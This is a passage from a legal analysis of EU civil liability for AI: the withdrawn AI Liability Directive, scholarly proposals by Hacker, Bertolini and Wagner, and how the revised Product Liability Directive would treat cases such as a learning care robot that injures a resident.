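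Hacker proposes strict liability for high-risk systems that should not cause harm at all, such as autonomous vehicles and medical AI. Other high-risk systems are meant to disadvantage some people, as when a bank uses credit scores to reject the lowest-ranked applicants. For these he proposes only a rebuttable presumption of a defect or fault and of causation. He would use similar presumptions for systems outside the high-risk category and for small and medium-sized firms. Consumers would generally be liable only for ordinary fault.

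This distinction partly answers Beckers and Teubner's objection that strict liability makes operators pay for lawful decisions, since a bank wouldn't owe compensation for every justified refusal of credit. For medical AI, Hacker accepts that operators may have to pay for lawful decisions. If a diagnostic system met the medical standard but missed a tumour that a better system would have found, strict liability could compensate the patient, but vicarious liability would not, because there was no wrongful decision.

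The results are reversed for credit scoring. If a bank chose and monitored its system carefully, but the system wrongly rejected an applicant, the bank might rebut Hacker's presumption of fault and pay nothing. Under vicarious liability, the bank would pay if the rejection breached a duty the bank owed the applicant. Hacker's proposal therefore closes the responsibility gap for physically dangerous systems but leaves some of it open for systems that judge people. Beckers and Teubner's model covers both kinds of system, but only when a decision was wrongful.

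Hacker (2024) returned to the proposal a year later in a study for the Parliament's research service, *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules*. He criticises the Commission for exploring too few policy options and for an abridged analysis of costs and benefits, especially those of strict liability. He recommends extending the AILD to general-purpose AI, other "high-impact" systems and software, and eventually turning it into a regulation on software liability. He also discusses combining fault-based and strict liability.

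Inside Privacy's *The EU Considers Changing the EU AI Liability Directive* describes some of Hacker's detailed recommendations. He recommends that claimants be able to obtain evidence by showing harm, the involvement of an AI system, and possibly that causation is not implausible. He would exclude competitors from this right to protect trade secrets. He also recommends joint liability along the AI value chain, the line of firms that contribute to a system. This resembles Beckers and Teubner's enterprise liability in that a victim can claim against a group of firms, but Beckers and Teubner also attribute the wrongful act itself to the group.

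### From the pause to the withdrawal

The Commission considered combining the rules on proof with strict liability for certain risky uses, possibly backed by compulsory insurance, but decided to start with the rules on proof and postpone the question of strict liability. Most of the businesses it consulted thought strict liability disproportionate, while citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported it. Member states would have had two years to implement the directive after it entered into force, and under Article 5 the Commission would have reviewed the question five years after that deadline. A proposal for strict liability might therefore have come only seven years after the directive became law.

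Negotiators suspended work on the AILD until the EU had adopted the AI Act, according to the European Parliament's page tracking the file, *AI liability directive*. On 24 July 2024 the European Commission's staff circulated an update, *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Most of the changes adapted the text to the AI Act, for instance by replacing "user" with "deployer". The update also listed a deployer's failure to monitor a high-risk system, or to suspend it where appropriate, as a separate fault. It kept the review of strict liability, and a deployer who had met every duty would still not have been liable.

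The Parliament's research service published Hacker's study on 19 September 2024. Members of the Legal Affairs Committee, which was in charge of the proposed directive, disagreed in December about whether the EU needed such rules at all. The committee held a hearing on 30 January 2025. On 11 February, the Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it intended to withdraw the proposal. The committee's rapporteur, Axel Voss, had planned a draft report for June 2025 and a plenary vote for February 2026.

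The Commission's stated reason for the withdrawal, as Frattone quotes it, was "no foreseeable agreement". She also notes that the announcement followed the AI Action Summit in Paris, where US Vice President JD Vance had criticised European regulation of AI. Frattone thinks American opposition may have affected the decision but adds that the proposal's prospects were already poor.

In May 2025 the Parliament's Internal Market and Consumer Protection Committee (IMCO) called the directive premature and unnecessary and asked the Legal Affairs Committee to propose its rejection. Some IMCO members had continued to support common rules, and civil society organisations had protested in an open letter to the Commission. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 with a notice in the Official Journal (C/2025/5423).

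Luca Nannini argues in *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* that the withdrawal makes the law more complicated by leaving companies with 27 diverging national regimes. The AILD would have reduced this problem only a little, because it would have given every country the same presumptions but left fault, compensable damage and much else to national law. Frattone expects the withdrawal to hurt victims more than businesses, which would have needed national lawyers even under the directive.

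### Bertolini's 2025 study

Between the announcement and the formal withdrawal, the Legal Affairs Committee received another study, dated 24 July 2025. Bertolini's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), which has the same title as his 2020 study, compares four options. He argues that withdrawing the AILD would be bad, but adopting it unchanged would be worse, because it would fragment the law just as much and also stand in the way of something better. Adding a specific fault rule for high-risk systems would, in his view, be an improvement. He recommends instead replacing fault altogether with strict liability for these systems, with a single responsible operator, ideally in a regulation.

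Bertolini doubts that courts would have used the AILD much. Claimants would have had to prove a good deal before its presumptions helped them, so judges would probably have turned to national rules they knew better, especially strict liability. He also thinks that treating fault as the breach of an AI-specific obligation fits badly with fields such as medical malpractice, where courts examine a particular doctor's conduct.

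Beckers and Teubner's criticism of ad hoc rules applies less to Bertolini's new proposal, because it sets one rule for all high-risk systems, whereas in 2020 he defended separate rules for each class of applications. He agrees with them that when people and machines collaborate closely, it is hard to establish who caused the damage. Like them in the German edition, he wants the victim to have a "one-stop shop", and he would let the costs be shared along the value chain afterwards. But he would make the operator pay whether or not the decision was wrongful, so the objection to liability for lawful conduct still applies. Other rules would continue to cover harm from systems outside the high-risk category, probably including K1.

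### The delay of the AI Act's duties

The withdrawal did not end the approach that Beckers and Teubner criticise. As Frattone explains on Verfassungsblog, national courts can still use the AI Act's obligations as benchmarks when they judge fault. For high-risk systems, however, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment had postponed these obligations to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

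Until the duties apply, a provider who trains a high-risk system on poor data does not breach the AI Act. Had the AILD been in force, its causal presumption would have been of little use against such providers, because only a breach of the Act's requirements counted as fault. Victims can still rely on general duties of care in national law, but they have to persuade a court of what a careful provider would have done. By Beckers and Teubner's reasoning, the delay widens the responsibility gap, since a company with fewer duties can more easily meet them all. Vicarious liability would depend less on the AI Act's timetable, because a court would ask whether the software's decision was wrongful.

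## 2022 to 2026: the revised Product Liability Directive

The Commission's other draft of September 2022 became law. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) replaces the Product Liability Directive (PLD) of 1985. The revised PLD applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules continue to cover older ones. An AI system already on sale could still come under the new rules, because under recital 40 a system that changes substantially through an update or its own continuous learning counts as newly released at the time of the change.

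Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In Germany, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a bill of 25 February, proposed the first full reform of product liability since 1989. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the Bundestag passed it in October and that the new rules apply from 9 December. Austria is late. Its public consultation ended on 12 November, and on 4 December Januschewsky (2026) wrote in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the government had still not sent parliament a bill. Until Austria passes one, victims there will probably have to rely on the old act, since a directive does not by itself bind private companies.

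### What changes for AI

The revised directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud or is supplied by subscription, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. Information is not a product, so the directive imposes no liability for the content of an e-book. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

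Suppose a care home buys a robot that keeps learning after delivery. Some months later it begins to lift residents too quickly and drops one, who breaks a hip. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider, among other things, how the robot's ability to learn affects its safety, and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it.

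A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates. The robot's maker therefore can't argue that the robot was safe on delivery and learned the unsafe behaviour in the care home.

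The resident can sue the robot's manufacturer and the manufacturer of any defective component. If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, the resident can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative or, if neither exists in the EU, the company that stores and ships the product. Distributors and some online platforms are liable only if they fail to name such a firm or their own supplier within a month. The resident cannot sue the care home under the directive for only using the robot, but could if the care home had substantially modified it without the manufacturer's consent, for instance by retraining it for a riskier task.

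Only natural persons can claim, and only for some kinds of damage:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and things used only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use professionally.

Compensation includes resulting material losses, such as the income a resident's daughter loses if she is herself injured. Januschewsky notes that the directive drops the old rule that victims bear the first €500 of property damage. Member states also may not cap damages, whereas the Parliament's 2020 draft on operator liability would have capped them.

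### Disclosure and presumptions

The resident still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. As under the withdrawn AI Liability Directive, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible, but here only once the resident has sued. It can also require the manufacturer to present technical evidence in an understandable form. The manufacturer can obtain evidence from the resident in the same way. Article 10 adds several presumptions, which the defendant can rebut.

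| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| Defect | The defendant fails to disclose the evidence |
| Defect | The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm |
| Defect | An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use |
| Causal link | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect |
| Defect, causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely |

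The last presumption matters most for AI. To show that proof is excessively difficult, the resident has to give arguments but not evidence, and does not have to explain how the robot's software works. The directive lists machine learning among the things that can make proof this difficult.

The revised PLD is broader than the withdrawn proposal in that disclosure does not depend on whether the AI Act classes a system as high-risk. A product that lacks legally required logging functions is presumed defective, but this presumption cannot yet rest on the AI Act's logging requirement for high-risk systems, which has been postponed.

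### Hidden fault liability

In the 2024 German edition, Beckers and Teubner describe product liability as a mixture of strict and fault liability in which fault clearly dominates, which is why they think it leaves the responsibility gap open. The edition addresses the law then in force and proposals for reform, among which it counts the extension to software. Beckers and Teubner expect the reforms to fail as the old law did, because a manufacturer would still be liable only if it breached a duty of care.

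The final text does not support this. Article 7 defines a defect by the safety of the product, and none of the seven defences in Article 11 allows a manufacturer to avoid liability by proving that it was careful. Compliance with the law is a defence only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect.

The development risk defence is the closest to a defence of due care. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The benchmark is the most advanced knowledge accessible, whatever the manufacturer itself knew. Suppose the robot's maker tested it as thoroughly as any competitor would, but a published test that nobody in the industry used would have revealed the problem. The maker would still be liable, even though a court might well find that it had taken reasonable care.

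For systems that learn, whether the defence succeeds depends largely on what counts as the defect. The maker could argue that nobody could have discovered that this robot would learn to hurry. The resident could answer that the defect was the robot's freedom to change its lifting speed at all, which was obvious from the start. Recital 32 supports the resident's argument, since it provides that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". But a recital only guides the interpretation of the articles, and the courts have not yet decided how this one fits with the defence.

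The relevant time is also unclear. Article 11 refers to the state of knowledge when the product reached the market "or" while the manufacturer controlled it. Recital 52 mentions only the period of control. If courts follow the recital, a manufacturer that can still update its robots loses the defence once research after launch makes the defect discoverable. Member states may also exclude the defence, either by keeping existing rules or by introducing new ones for specific types of product if the public interest justifies it. A country could therefore make manufacturers of care robots liable even for undiscoverable defects.

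Beckers and Teubner's objection is stronger where the product may not be defective. Nobody is entitled to expect that a care robot will never drop anyone. If the robot drops one resident in a million lifts and human nurses drop ten, a court may decide that it is safe enough, and the manufacturer then owes nothing to the resident who fell. To decide how many falls are acceptable, the court will probably ask whether a safer design was available at a reasonable cost, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer took enough care. Under vicarious liability, the court would instead assess the single lift, and the care home would have to pay if a nurse who lifted the resident in the same way would have breached a duty.

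A liability gap therefore remains, but it is narrower than Beckers and Teubner suggest. It consists of harm from undiscoverable defects and from wrong decisions by products that are safe overall. The manufacturer of an unsafe product can still be liable even if it was careful.

### An object judged by its conduct

Beckers and Teubner also see a contradiction in applying product liability to algorithms. The law classifies the algorithm as a defective object but judges its behaviour by a standard of care, often a stricter one than a human would face, because algorithms have different abilities. They call this a hidden liability for conduct and ask whether the law should instead exclude product liability from the outset and apply liability for actions.

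The wording of the revised PLD partly supports Beckers and Teubner. In recital 32 the Parliament and the Council write of "hazardous product behaviour", an odd phrase for an ordinary product such as a kettle. But the law has long judged objects by what they do. A smoke alarm that stays silent in a fire is defective because it failed at its task, and a court can reach that result without treating the alarm as an actor. A care robot that drops people can be judged in the same way. Their objection has more force when software exercises judgement on someone's behalf, for example in deciding whether to sell a client's shares. A broker's duties describe what the client was entitled to expect better than "safety" does.

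It is also unclear how far Beckers and Teubner want to go. In the Yale article, they kept product liability alongside vicarious liability. The two positions are compatible if product liability covers badly built software and vicarious liability covers wrong decisions by well-built software. But a victim will often not know which caused the harm, and would be wise to plead both kinds of liability.

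### Manufacturer or user

In *Liability Rules for the Digital Age* (2022), Gerhard Wagner, a private law scholar at Humboldt University in Berlin, argues that the Commission was right to concentrate on manufacturers and to drop the Parliament's plan for strict operator liability. He discusses the Commission's drafts, but his reasoning applies equally to the final directive. In his view, users of an autonomous system lose most of their influence over what it does. The driver of a self-driving car becomes a passenger, and bus passengers are not liable when the bus crashes. The manufacturer programmed the system and usually keeps some control through updates, so liability gives it a reason to make the system safer.

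Strict liability would give users one useful incentive, which is to use the system less. Wagner answers that the manufacturer can create the same incentive by charging according to use, much as motor insurers already adjust their premiums. Users would still be liable for their own fault, and German car keepers would still be strictly liable for accidents.

Beckers and Teubner respond to this kind of argument by saying that different people create different risks, and each should bear the risks they create. On that view, the manufacturer is liable for bad programming and the user for the decision to delegate.

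Wagner's argument works best for products with a fixed use. A carmaker knows that its car will drive on roads, can estimate how often it will crash, and can include the cost in the price. The maker of a general-purpose language model may not know whether a customer is using it to write birthday greetings or to manage a pension fund, and the amount of text the model produces is a poor guide to the possible loss. Here the user knows more about the stakes and can decide not to delegate the task. A broker who uses software to manage clients' money is also unlike a bus passenger, because the broker sells the service that the software helps provide.

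The two sides are closer than they appear here. Wagner mainly opposes strict liability for operators, which Beckers and Teubner also reject, and both sides oppose electronic persons for now. But Wagner's point about control also applies to vicarious liability, since a careful user would have to pay for a wrong decision that no further precaution could have prevented. Beckers and Teubner accept this result because an employer is in the same position when a well-chosen employee makes a mistake.

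Wagner cites Beckers and Teubner's book in a footnote on how autonomous systems make decisions. The directive does not cite it, but all 21 of its footnotes refer to EU documents, as is expected in legislation, so they do not show which scholars its drafters had read.

### Investment loss, reputation and market loss

Beckers and Teubner did not apply the final directive to K1, the Panama Papers or the flash crash. The analysis here is this report's own and assumes that all the software involved reached the market after 9 December 2026.

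Li's loss on K1 was purely financial. Under Recital 24, pure economic loss should not by itself trigger liability, and none of the kinds of damage listed in Article 6 covers trading losses. Li would recover nothing from K1's manufacturer, even with conclusive proof that the software was defective. Li could still pursue the claim against Costa, because the directive does not affect contract law or liability under national law on other grounds.

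In the Panama Papers case, a falsely accused company could not claim, because it is not a natural person. A falsely accused individual could not claim for damage to reputation. If the accusation caused a medically recognised depression, the directive would in principle cover treatment costs and income lost through illness, but not income lost because clients left. The individual would also have to prove that a product was defective. The published article is information, which the directive does not treat as a product. The sorting software ran as its makers intended, so a court would have to find that its ordinary error rate made it unsafe. That seems unlikely for a tool whose output journalists were supposed to check.

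The flash crash investors' claims would fail for the same reason as Li's. But the directive could help people who are physically harmed by interconnected systems. Suppose delivery drones from several makers avoid collisions well enough alone, but react to one another until one falls on a pedestrian. Because courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products, they could find the drone defective even though it worked well in isolation. The pedestrian would then have a claim against a manufacturer and would not need Beckers and Teubner's fund.

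The claims in all three cases therefore fail because of the type of damage, whether or not there was a defect or a breach of duty. The cases illustrate well what product liability leaves out, but they are a poor test of whether it is hidden fault liability. Beckers and Teubner's care robot is a better test of that because it can injure people.

### Joint liability and compensation schemes

If two or more firms are liable for the same damage, Article 12 lets the victim claim the whole sum from any of them. If the care robot dropped the resident because of defective vision software from another company, the resident could sue either the robot's maker or the software firm. Whichever paid could seek a contribution from the other under national law. However, a small software firm may agree with the manufacturer of the finished product that the manufacturer will not seek repayment from it. The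 robot's maker would then bear the whole loss, even though the software firm caused the defect.

For the victim, this works much like enterprise liability, where one member of the network can pay first and recover shares from the rest. But suppose a nurse and the robot lift the resident together, the resident falls, and nobody can tell whose decision was wrong. Under the directive, manufacturers would be liable only if the robot or one of its components were defective. Under enterprise liability, the wrongful lift would count as the joint act of nurse and robot, and the members of the network would have to pay even without a defect. These could include the care home, which is not liable under the directive because it only uses the robot.

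Article 8 also allows member states to compensate victims of defective products through national schemes, preferably without public money. The schemes may pay when the liable firm is insolvent or when nobody can be held liable under the directive, so they could help a victim whose claim fails because of the development risk defence. A scheme funded by an industry levy would resemble Beckers and Teubner's fund, except that it would require a defective product rather than an unlawful decision by interconnected algorithms.

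Member states may not make product liability stricter or more lenient unless the revised directive allows it, whereas the AI Liability Directive would have set only a minimum. But since the revised directive preserves national claims that rest on something other than a defect, a legislature could probably still introduce vicarious liability for the users of algorithms. Enterprise liability is less certain because it would usually make the producer pay first, and a producer could argue that this is in effect stricter product liability. The best reply would be that the claim rests on the group's wrongful decision and requires no defect.
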